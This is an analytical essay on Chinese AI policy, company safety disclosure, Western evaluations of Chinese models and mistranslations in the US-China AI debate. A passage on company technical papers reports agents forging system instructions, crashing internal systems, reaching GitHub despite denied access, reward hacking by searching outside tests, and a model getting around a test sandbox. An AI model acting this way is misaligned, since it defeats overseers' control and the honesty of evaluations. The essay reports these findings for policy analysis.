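Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that academics were still debating AI governance intensely but that much of the debate seemed to have little influence on policy. The fate of the draft laws fits this view, but Article 20 is an exception. The likelier explanation is that Beijing could adopt Article 20 much more easily, though it may instead have listened to academics more in 2021. Loosening delivery deadlines annoyed two companies that were already unpopular. A general AI law would force ministries to agree on who regulates what and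 might slow an industry that the leadership wants to grow.

A mid-sized proposal may help settle this. In a paper covered by AI Safety in China in 2026, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University suggested sorting open-source models into three tiers by how capable they are and how widely they could spread. They also want a permanent centre to assess the risks. Beijing has hinted at tiered governance for open-weight models. If the eventual rules use tiers like theirs, Geopolitechs was too pessimistic.

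### What professors may say

Sheehan found the Chinese debate on AI regulation unusually open, perhaps because the subject is new and technical and no ministry has spent decades defending a position on it. Professors can even predict disaster, as Yao did at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai when he said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". The warning doesn't seem to have hurt his standing, and he was a leading figure in CnAISDA when it launched the following year.

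Politics limits Chinese academics' influence. Few scholars will argue against Party ideology, nobody will entertain a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes, and the range of sensitive subjects has grown under his rule. University presidents are generally Party officials, which helps keep research in line with national goals. These constraints make it hard to tell whether a professor who never criticises the political questions in the chatbot tests approves of them or is just being careful. Professors' statements about loss of control over AI are better evidence of their own views, because they are freer to disagree about it.

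### Spokesmen and mouthpieces

Foreigners can make the mistake of assuming that a Chinese professor speaks for the state, or of dismissing every professor as its mouthpiece. Americans made both mistakes in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to join a Capitol panel on the existential risk of AI.

Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026) called Xue Lan and Zeng Yi "Chinese AI governance officials". The description has some basis, since both men advise on policy, but neither can bind a company or commit the government. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, backed by the science ministry, that gives advice and issues principles. Zeng is a member, and has told TIME that he is "highly involved in policymaking".

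Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four panellists, including Xue and Zeng, thought prominent warnings about AI were not overstated. One of those warnings was Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Anyone who took Xue and Zeng for officials would have concluded that Beijing accepts that estimate, though Xi's calls for human control do not go nearly that far.

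Other critics objected to hearing from them at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", in a post quoted in Domino Theory's *Report alleges Chinese influence behind the AI data center pushback*. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but that Americans shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. Both men objected before the panel began, so they were judging the speakers by nationality or affiliation. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American and Chinese scientists could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

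Some suspicion was reasonable, since Xue called international AI governance fragmented and partly blamed tensions between the United States and China, which is close to what a Chinese diplomat might say. But Zeng talked about his institute's benchmark, which covers 94 classes of safety threat, and other researchers can examine a benchmark whatever they think of the Party.

How much a professor's statement reveals about policy depends partly on the capacity in which he is speaking. When Zhou Bowen, as chair of TC260's working group, describes a draft standard, companies can expect to deal with something like it. But he is speaking for his laboratory when he tells a conference that safety should rise as fast as capability.

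## What do Chinese AI companies aim for, and how do they test their models?

Companies mostly determine whether safety keeps up with capability in China, because firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) train most of the country's strongest models. Outsiders know a fair amount about these companies' goals but much less about how they test their models.

### What the founders say they want

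In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a closed-door meeting with investors, and someone leaked a transcript. According to Thompson, it shows that Liang is devoted to building AGI. Liang had an obvious reason to sound ambitious in front of investors, but he wasn't addressing Washington or the Chinese public, and his remarks match DeepSeek's publicly stated goal.

Martin Chorzempa relied largely on statements like these when he told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI more than most people think. He says that Moonshot gives its goal as AGI and globalisation, and that other Chinese companies talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement. According to Colville, who now writes the newsletter AI Under Heaven, Z.AI co-founder Tang Jie has gone further and named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as the company's goals. ChinaTalk's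 *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June 2026 Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year.

In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI development, writes that Chinese scientists tend to think human-level intelligence will require robots that learn by acting in the physical world. Americans are more likely to expect a faster route, in which software improves software and progress suddenly accelerates. Qian suspects that each side expects the future its resources favour, since China makes many robot parts but has few advanced chips, while America has the chips.

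Qian and Chorzempa could both be right, because she mostly describes how researchers expect AGI to arrive, while he describes whether companies want it. But Tang's remarks fit her account badly, as do the papers Chinese researchers have begun to publish on "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without human help. An American official who looks only for a copy of OpenAI might miss a Chinese AGI project built around robots, but some Chinese companies do resemble OpenAI.

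Companies that aim for AGI still need the computing power to build it. Alvin Wang Graylin, in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), says that Chinese laboratories have learned to manage their shortage of chips, but that one drawback is the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese hardware. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, saw early signs of AI doing AI research in Moonshot's Kimi K3, along with some brittleness. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian warns that Western observers of Chinese AI often mistake ambitions for achievements. That warning applies to Tang's forecast, and to Liang's transcript if someone cites it as proof that DeepSeek is close to AGI.

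The view that China doesn't believe in AGI is therefore more accurate about the government than about the companies. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as something that helps many industries, and that China's leaders, unlike Americans, don't judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer.

Chorzempa also said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can rely on American work on alignment and security. This would give them less reason to do their own. Relying on American work is also risky for companies that release their models' weights, because some American defences, such as filters that screen conversations, run on the developer's servers and aren't included in a downloaded model.

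### What 857 releases show

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Its researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results for a named model, such as how often it produced harmful answers or whether it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). They found results for 31 releases, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express. Only nine had results at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

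The 3.6% figure is easy to misuse. The news site Arab48 explains that SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's results towards its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in ten sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest, it would score 10%. The sample also combines 116 research models with 741 meant for products. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

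The review measures disclosure, as Baptista points out in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, so it does not show that companies skipped the tests. Under Chinese law, a company must put at least 1,000 test questions to a chatbot before filing it, but no rule requires the company to publish the answers. Some of the 813 releases without published results almost certainly went through such tests, even if the tests dealt mainly with content.

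SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its review can't show how far China trails them. The leading American companies publish safety reports for some major launches. A more serious finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The number of small models in the sample can't explain this finding.

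Concordia AI's count looks much more favorable. It found that five of China's ten leading AI firms reported safety results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The other five published none, in a year when their models improved quickly. The two counts are compatible because Concordia AI counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted releases. If a company published safety results for only one of its 20 models, Concordia AI would count the company as reporting, while SemiAnalysis would count 19 releases without results.

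### What DeepSeek has and hasn't published

DeepSeek is an example of why a company's practices are hard to infer from its papers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* says that the company documented no safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model. But DeepSeek says in a general document about its training that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and has internal systems for managing risk. Outsiders can't check these claims without results for a particular model.

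But DeepSeek has also published results that made it look bad. In one technical paper, it reported a jailbreaking rate up to three times higher than those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Lingua Sinica noted. Colville read the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming about misbehaving agents. Its model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached the code-sharing site GitHub even though the developers had denied it access.

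Other companies admitted to milder versions of the same problem, known as reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well instead of doing its task. Xiaomi and Z.AI reported agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, but didn't mention a tendency to leave the sandbox for answers. Colville calls MiniMax the most opaque. The company openly described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but didn't say whether its agents had tried to escape.

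No Chinese paper that Colville read reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming someone else's systems, and he says no outside evaluator has shown this either. This seems to conflict with the Reuters report that Kimi K3 got around a British test sandbox in August, unless that sandbox was badly configured. That was the case with another sandbox, which an American start-up used to test the same model that month.

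If a Chinese company had an accident like OpenAI's, the public might never hear of it, because companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Government rules can also discourage companies that want to disclose more. Z.AI published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases.

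### Chinese outsiders who test the models

CAICT has tested many Chinese models, but it anonymises most of its results. Of the 15 coding models whose ratings it released in July 2025, nine came from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. CAICT put one model in its safest category, "controllable", and rated three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk (ChinAI, 2026).

CAICT has also tested reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer. In a test with the company Ant Group, 6% of the reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. Another Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it. CAICT didn't name that model, so the result is of little use to customers choosing between models.

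CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. Participation is voluntary, so companies that expect poor results can opt out.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform doesn't rely on developers to volunteer for testing. It began in 2025 with models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and that most outside tests happen only once. The platform instead tracks every developer over time on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. AI Safety in China announced the first results for 2026 in May. Safeguards against misuse had improved, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. The platform covers American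 companies too, so the stagnation isn't specific to China.

### What Western governments found

The American government's tests of Chinese models began with DeepSeek. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that it had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and that DeepSeek's lagged in performance, cost and security. (The centre's name now ends in "Super Intelligence", according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak or hijack than the American ones, and they repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports.

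In its next DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The Commerce Department has an interest in American companies' success, so a reader might discount its findings somewhat, but this one favors DeepSeek.

That evaluation, from spring 2026, measured only what V4 could do, not how safely it did it. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. To combine them, it borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

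p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times V4's odds, so it would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks on which V4 had an even chance.

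CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the company's own results suggested about two. The choice of tests seems to explain most of the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, V4 solved 74% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a coding test that CAISI had kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. The same problem affects safety results, which is a reason to want outside testing even when a company publishes a lot.

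In July 2026 the British and American institutes together tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the model's weights, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table gives the main figures, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

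| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | Z.AI's GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps completed in a simulated company network, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. It was well behind the American models, but the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public gets the American models with those safeguards on, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive work. An ordinary attacker might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is less capable.

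An outside evaluation of GLM-5.2 similarly found that the model was only a few months behind the best American ones in capability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

These tests cover a few models, and companies can change their safeguards. By October, AI Safety in China was reporting that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyber offence. Western governments have also tested Chinese models too rarely to follow such changes. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines* that by June 2026 the American government had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months late. He wants one within 72 hours of each release. The Kimi K3 assessment took less than two weeks.

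### Promises

Concordia AI (2025) reported early that year that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of voluntary AI Safety Commitments. A slightly expanded version that July put a little more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round.

Some Chinese companies had also signed the international commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled these commitments, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. *Emergency Response Measures* adds that none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy, a document setting out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework for open-weight models that Concordia AI worked on with Z.AI in 2026 is a step towards such a policy.

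The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Z.AI more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with building some safety research into its products. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, but neither did Musk's xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The headline suggests that weak safety promises are not unique to Chinese companies.

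### Should they release the weights?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or fix every copy. Chinese companies still publish weights, and people inside and outside China disagree about whether they should.

China benefits greatly from open models. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that even Japan's largest model, Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Open models can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used some to fight off OpenAI's runaway agents in July.

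The risk grows as the models improve. UK AISI (2026) estimated that the best open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If that lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model within a year that matches the cyber skills of today's closed American models, without their safeguards. The institute cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

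Chinese officials have not settled how open the country's AI models should be. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Ten days earlier, Reuters had reported that officials were talking with Chinese companies about limiting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Those talks preceded October's draft export controls, which left room for open weights. Meanwhile, the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and TC260 is drafting rules for how companies release open models and how others reuse them.

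Trivium China (2026) said in July that regulators had no standard way to block a model before its release or decide who may use it. An article in Compliance Week describes three options for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos: publish the weights, give access in stages through vetted channels, or keep the full system inside the government and release a reduced version. The author thinks the existing filing system best suits staged access, if regulators extend it to cover what a model can do as well as what a chatbot says. Z.AI has already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3.

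Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing didn't consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since it allowed all three. That seems right, but officials may have accepted the risk without measuring it, because no rule required anyone to tell them how well these models could attack computer networks.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that open release is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, backed by state policy and capital. The state certainly supports open release now, but in July it was discussing whether to restrict it, which a government with a settled strategy would be unlikely to do. It is at least as likely that companies short of chips found open release a good way to win users, and that the state recognized its usefulness afterwards.

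Samm Sacks has a more practical answer to American worries. According to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, she argues that it matters who owns and operates the server a model runs on, not who made the model. This is a good answer for a company afraid of sending its data to China, but it doesn't help with misuse, because an attacker can run the model on a private server too.

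### Racing without safety, or safe because of the rules?

The claim that "China races without safety" is about half right. Several Chinese companies do want AGI, and some want self-improving AI, although they have less computing power than American companies and mostly follow them. But they also pay some attention to safety. They test what their chatbots say, some have described their agents' bad behaviour in embarrassing detail, and Moonshot and Z.AI have recently held some things back. They have not shown the public that they test their strongest models for catastrophic misuse or loss of control before releasing them. They may do so privately, but outside testers found weak safeguards in some models, which suggests that any such tests haven't led to enough changes in the product.

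The claim that China's rules make its models safe is further from the truth. The rules probably make a chatbot less likely to insult or mislead an ordinary user in China. But China has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, and its model Kimi K3 still helped the British and American testers with attacks. American companies have far fewer legal duties, yet they have put stronger safeguards on their public models. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan explained that China does not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find a model's weaknesses) of frontier models. She said regulation at that level depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

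## Why do Western misreadings arise and persist?

English translations of China's main AI rules are free online, so an official who thinks China has none could correct that mistake in an afternoon. Missing information explains only some Western errors. Others begin with a badly translated phrase, and some last because people find them useful in arguments about something else.

### Ambiguous words and loaded translations

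Like *anquan*, the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is ambiguous in Chinese AI policy. It can mean "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI", which only has to be useful in many industries. A translator who picks the first meaning can make an industrial plan look like part of a race to build AGI.

In April 2023 the official summary of a Politburo meeting promoted "general artificial intelligence" for the first time. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* used the stronger reading, "AGI", in its title. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, used the more cautious phrase "general artificial intelligence systems". People's Daily later explained that the term meant "general" as opposed to "specialised" AI. ChinaTalk reported this explanation too, according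 to an essay by Kyle Chan in Personal Learnings' *High Capacity Library*.

Explaining that 通用人工智能 can mean either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI" didn't end the confusion. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued that the State Council had written AGI-linked targets into its AI+ plan. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* objects that "general-purpose AI" fits much of Jamestown's evidence better. A 2026 forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, rests on less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. That passage tells officials to "explore" paths for developing 通用人工智能, and a reader replied to the post with the same objection.

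William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the objectors are wrong. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They also point out that Pei Wang, the researcher who proposed the Chinese term, meant it as a name for AGI.

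Some Chinese authors do mean AGI. In January 2025 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, published a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University. They wrote out the Chinese term once and then used the English letters "AGI". They asked whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, and how to guard against an enemy using one in a surprise attack. The translator found no follow-up in the Chinese military press, so the article is weak evidence of an AGI programme. But it is evidence against the claim that nobody in the Chinese state thinks about AGI. The article had received almost no attention in the West.

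The right translation depends on the document. "General-purpose AI" is the safer default for central policy texts because of the People's Daily explanation, but "AGI" is plainly right for DeepSeek's statements about its own goals.

Loaded translations also affect the wider debate about China's intentions. In a 2024 Foreign Affairs article, Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, quoted Xi as telling Vladimir Putin that "we are the ones driving these changes together", referring to the greatest changes in 100 years. They concluded that Xi saw himself as an architect of worldwide turmoil.

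A South China Morning Post article, republished by Pearls and Irritations as *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, retranslated Xi's remark from the footage. In its version, Xi says that "this" is also part of changes unseen in a century, and suggests that he and Putin promote it together. The clip doesn't include the whole conversation, so it's unclear what "this" was. The corrected sentence is weak evidence that Xi wants to upend the world order, though he may well want to.

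The same article covers *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), a RAND study that accused several prominent China specialists of choosing unduly hawkish English translations. For example, Rush Doshi, later an official in Biden's National Security Council, translated *xianshouqi*, a term from board games, as "offensive moves", while RAND's researchers preferred "taking the initiative". RAND has now withdrawn the study for further review, according to its page for the study. Until the review ends, the study is weak support for a general charge of bias, although readers of Chinese can still check the individual phrases.

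Beijing's own English translations can mislead in the other direction. In a January 2025 call with Marco Rubio, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, used a proverb that, as a warning, means roughly "you had better know what you are doing". The official English version was "I hope you will act accordingly", and Rubio later denied that Wang had warned him of anything.

### Drafts, and final texts that nobody can find

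When the CAC published its draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, Western commentators asked whether they would cripple Chinese laboratories. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, expected regulators to soften the draft. That June, he explained in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that Chinese regulators often soften drafts, and had done so with rules on storing data inside China. The CAC published its softer final version the next month. People who took the draft for settled law could have avoided the mistake by knowing how Chinese rule-making works, even if they couldn't read Chinese.

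The final text of a Chinese standard may not be public, which makes it harder for Western readers to know what it requires. In the autumn of 2025, CSET translated two draft standards, one on labelling data and one on training data. Both drafts dated from April 2024, and China had issued the final versions in April 2025. By 19 December, CSET still hadn't found a full public copy of either final version, so the best texts available in English were drafts that regulators had already replaced.

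Western readers can also mistake expert proposals for official drafts. An English translators' note, for example, described a scholars' draft as China's "proposed AI Law". The *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a reading list by volunteers with a background in China studies, warns that the two best-known "AI laws" are unofficial, but someone who finds one of them through a search engine may never see that warning.

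China restricts information about much more than standards. Many Chinese government websites don't open from abroad, though bad network connections seem to cause more of the failures than deliberate blocking does. According to *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), a report by the American education charity USCET, China denies visas to some American scholars because of what they study, and censorship has reduced what researchers can learn from academics, the media and official data. USCET also found that useful research continues and that incidents involving American scholars are extremely rare.

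Missing evidence leads people to opposite conclusions. One analyst finds no published Chinese plan for AGI and concludes that none exists, while another concludes that it must be secret. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race story largely an American creation, acknowledged that he couldn't see into China's defence sector. This gap weakens his argument but doesn't support the opposite one.

### Plans mistaken for achievements

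In July 2017 the State Council published a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ding says many Western observers assumed that China already led, and prominent people called the plan a "Sputnik moment". He saw the same reaction to Wu Dao 2.0, a large Chinese model that attracted much attention abroad even though its developers released neither a paper nor a public way to use it.

Western readers also misjudge the audience for State Council plans. Ministries across the government contribute to these plans, and ambitious local officials study them for hints about what to promote. ChinaTalk describes a more recent one, which includes a passage on methods in philosophical research, as "comprehensive to the point of being overstretched". Such plans are better evidence of how local officials will try to please Beijing than of what China can build.

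The 2017 plan can also give readers an incomplete picture of China's AI policy. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares the plan with the EU's AI Act and concludes that Europe frames AI as a matter of risk, while China frames it as a matter of national strength. But the commentary compares a law with an industrial strategy and never mentions China's binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes or chatbots. China would look much more worried about risk if the comparison used those rules instead.

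Corrections to misreadings also go out of date. In June 2023, Ding estimated that Chinese language models were one and a half to two years behind American ones. That was a useful answer to talk of a "Sputnik moment", but anyone who repeats it in 2026 underestimates Chinese models, since most recent estimates put the gap at months.

### A claim traced to its source

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI is the clearest case of an official Western body going further than its Chinese evidence. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, followed the claim back:

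1. The 2017 plan says that China's AI should reach "world-leading levels" by 2030. The usual English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).
2. In November 2024 the commission reported to Congress that China wanted to lead the world in AI, and made the AGI programme its top recommendation.
3. That day Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The news agency printed the remark without a challenge in a story of about 300 words.
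4. Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence. It mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that America race to build it.

The plan's economic target suggests ordinary industrial ambition rather than a pursuit of AGI. The plan aimed for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely puts at about $190 billion. A market forecast for China that year was $155 billion. By contrast, some forecasters expect AGI to more than double income per person every year.

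The commission quoted the plan accurately but mistook a wish to lead an industry for an attempt to build one particular machine, and Helberg made the same error more clearly. The report also referred repeatedly to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model", so the commission may not have thought hard about the difference between the two. Helberg didn't answer Lovely's request for comment and may have had evidence that the report left out. What DeepSeek's founder and others have since said about AGI makes Helberg's remark look more accurate about some companies, but it doesn't show that China has a state programme that an American Manhattan Project would be answering.

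The commission corrects factual mistakes. For example, its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) fixes a chart that misdescribed aspects of China's involvement in a disinformation campaign. An unsupported inference is harder to correct because there may be no single false sentence to remove.

### Expecting Beijing to have Western fears

Chan complained in September 2026 that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their concerns. This assumption can ruin a negotiation. If an American proposes a slowdown because superhuman AI may soon escape control, the proposal addresses a danger that, in Chan's view, Chinese policymakers think is far off. They might be more willing to discuss agents that hack Chinese companies.

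Western readers can misread the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 by assuming that "safety" means the same thing in China as in the West. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in the commitments "a surprising consensus" with American developers on safeguards. Jack Clark of Anthropic went further in 2025, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Alex Colville disputed both in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He found that ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the chatbot standard, whose list of risks starts with political content. He took this as a sign of what they meant by "safety" in the commitments.

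Colville's evidence shows that the companies knew the Party's meaning of *anquan*, but they may also have meant something else by it, since a company can want both to pass its filing and to keep its models from going rogue. Singer's reading is uncertain too, because the signatories released the text in English as well as Chinese and might have chosen words that foreigners would like. The safety tests the companies run on their strongest models, if any, would be better evidence for either reading.

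### Too few people who read Chinese

Fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, down from 11,000 in 2019, and USCET says most of them are undergraduates on short programmes. Fulbright and Boren fellowships, which used to pay for longer stays, are still unavailable for mainland China. Many students also fear that time there would keep them from getting a security clearance, while federal agencies struggle to recruit people who know the country.

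USCET expects a critical shortage of experts within a decade, as today's specialists retire. The lack of students in 2026 came too late to explain the commission's 2024 report, but the government was already short of experts. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that many of the offices working on competition with China had no Chinese-language expertise of their own.

The US government translates Chinese documents, but the well-funded work happens in the intelligence agencies, whose translations most policymakers can't easily get, according to the Office of Senator Baldwin's *Baldwin and Gallagher Push to Create Program to Boost Research into China*. A bipartisan 2021 bill to set up a public translation centre did not become law, according to The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers*. Members of both parties tried again in April 2024, and the Office of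 Congressman Castro (2024) warned against letting competitors "know more about us than we know about them".

A bipartisan congressional commission has since called for a major expansion of Mandarin teaching, partly to avoid misreading Beijing, according to StratNews Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Expansion Of Mandarin, Tibetan And Uyghur Studies*. But in September 2025 the Education Department told the University of Michigan that its language and area studies programmes did not "advance American interests or values". The university lost about $3.4 million a year, according to the University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *Resolution in Support of Foreign Language Teaching at the University of Michigan*. Student demand had already weakened. Total American enrolment in foreign-language courses fell 16.6% between 2016 and 2021, according to Inside Higher Ed.

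None of these figures shows how many officials can read a CAC notice, and none covers Brussels or London. Machine translation helps, but the software still has to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. Fluency doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Pottinger and everyone else whose translations RAND criticised could read Chinese.

### The people in between

A policymaker who doesn't read Chinese depends on a small group of people who do. One of them is Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter. According to his *Public Engagement* page, the newsletter has more than 17,000 subscribers, and he has testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee and twice to the U.S.-China Commission.

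These intermediaries have different positions, which affect what they notice. Concordia AI is based in Beijing, has worked with Z.AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and reports on both. It has close contact with influential people, but more to lose than an outsider by offending them. It still publishes unwelcome findings, such as its count of leading firms that release no safety results.

Matt Sheehan works at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank that takes no institutional positions on policy. His research relies partly on interviews with people who advised Chinese regulators, and Colville notes that two scientists who contributed to the chatbot standard had co-written a paper with Sheehan and Singer. Sheehan learned where Article 20 came from through such contacts, but they may also incline a researcher to see good faith. The China Media Project studies how the Party controls information,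 so its staff are quick to find censorship and perhaps slower to credit anything else.

The publications are also funded differently. ChinAI relies on voluntary payments from readers, and those who don't pay get the same content. The China AI Bulletin, a fortnightly digest, is published by the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that exists to promote international cooperation on extreme AI risks. *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* says that discussions of such cooperation often involve people with "an incomplete or outdated picture" of China. That is probably true, though the publisher of a digest has an interest in saying so. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, includes opposing views, and in 2025 it ran a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI.

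Even specialists who agree on the wording of a text can disagree about its importance. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Politburo's AI session of April 2025, one contributor concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed from earlier messages. Concordia AI pointed to new wording on monitoring and emergency response. All three readings have some basis in the same short summary. A congressional aide who can't read that summary will have to choose between them based on the analysts' reputations or the senator's existing views.

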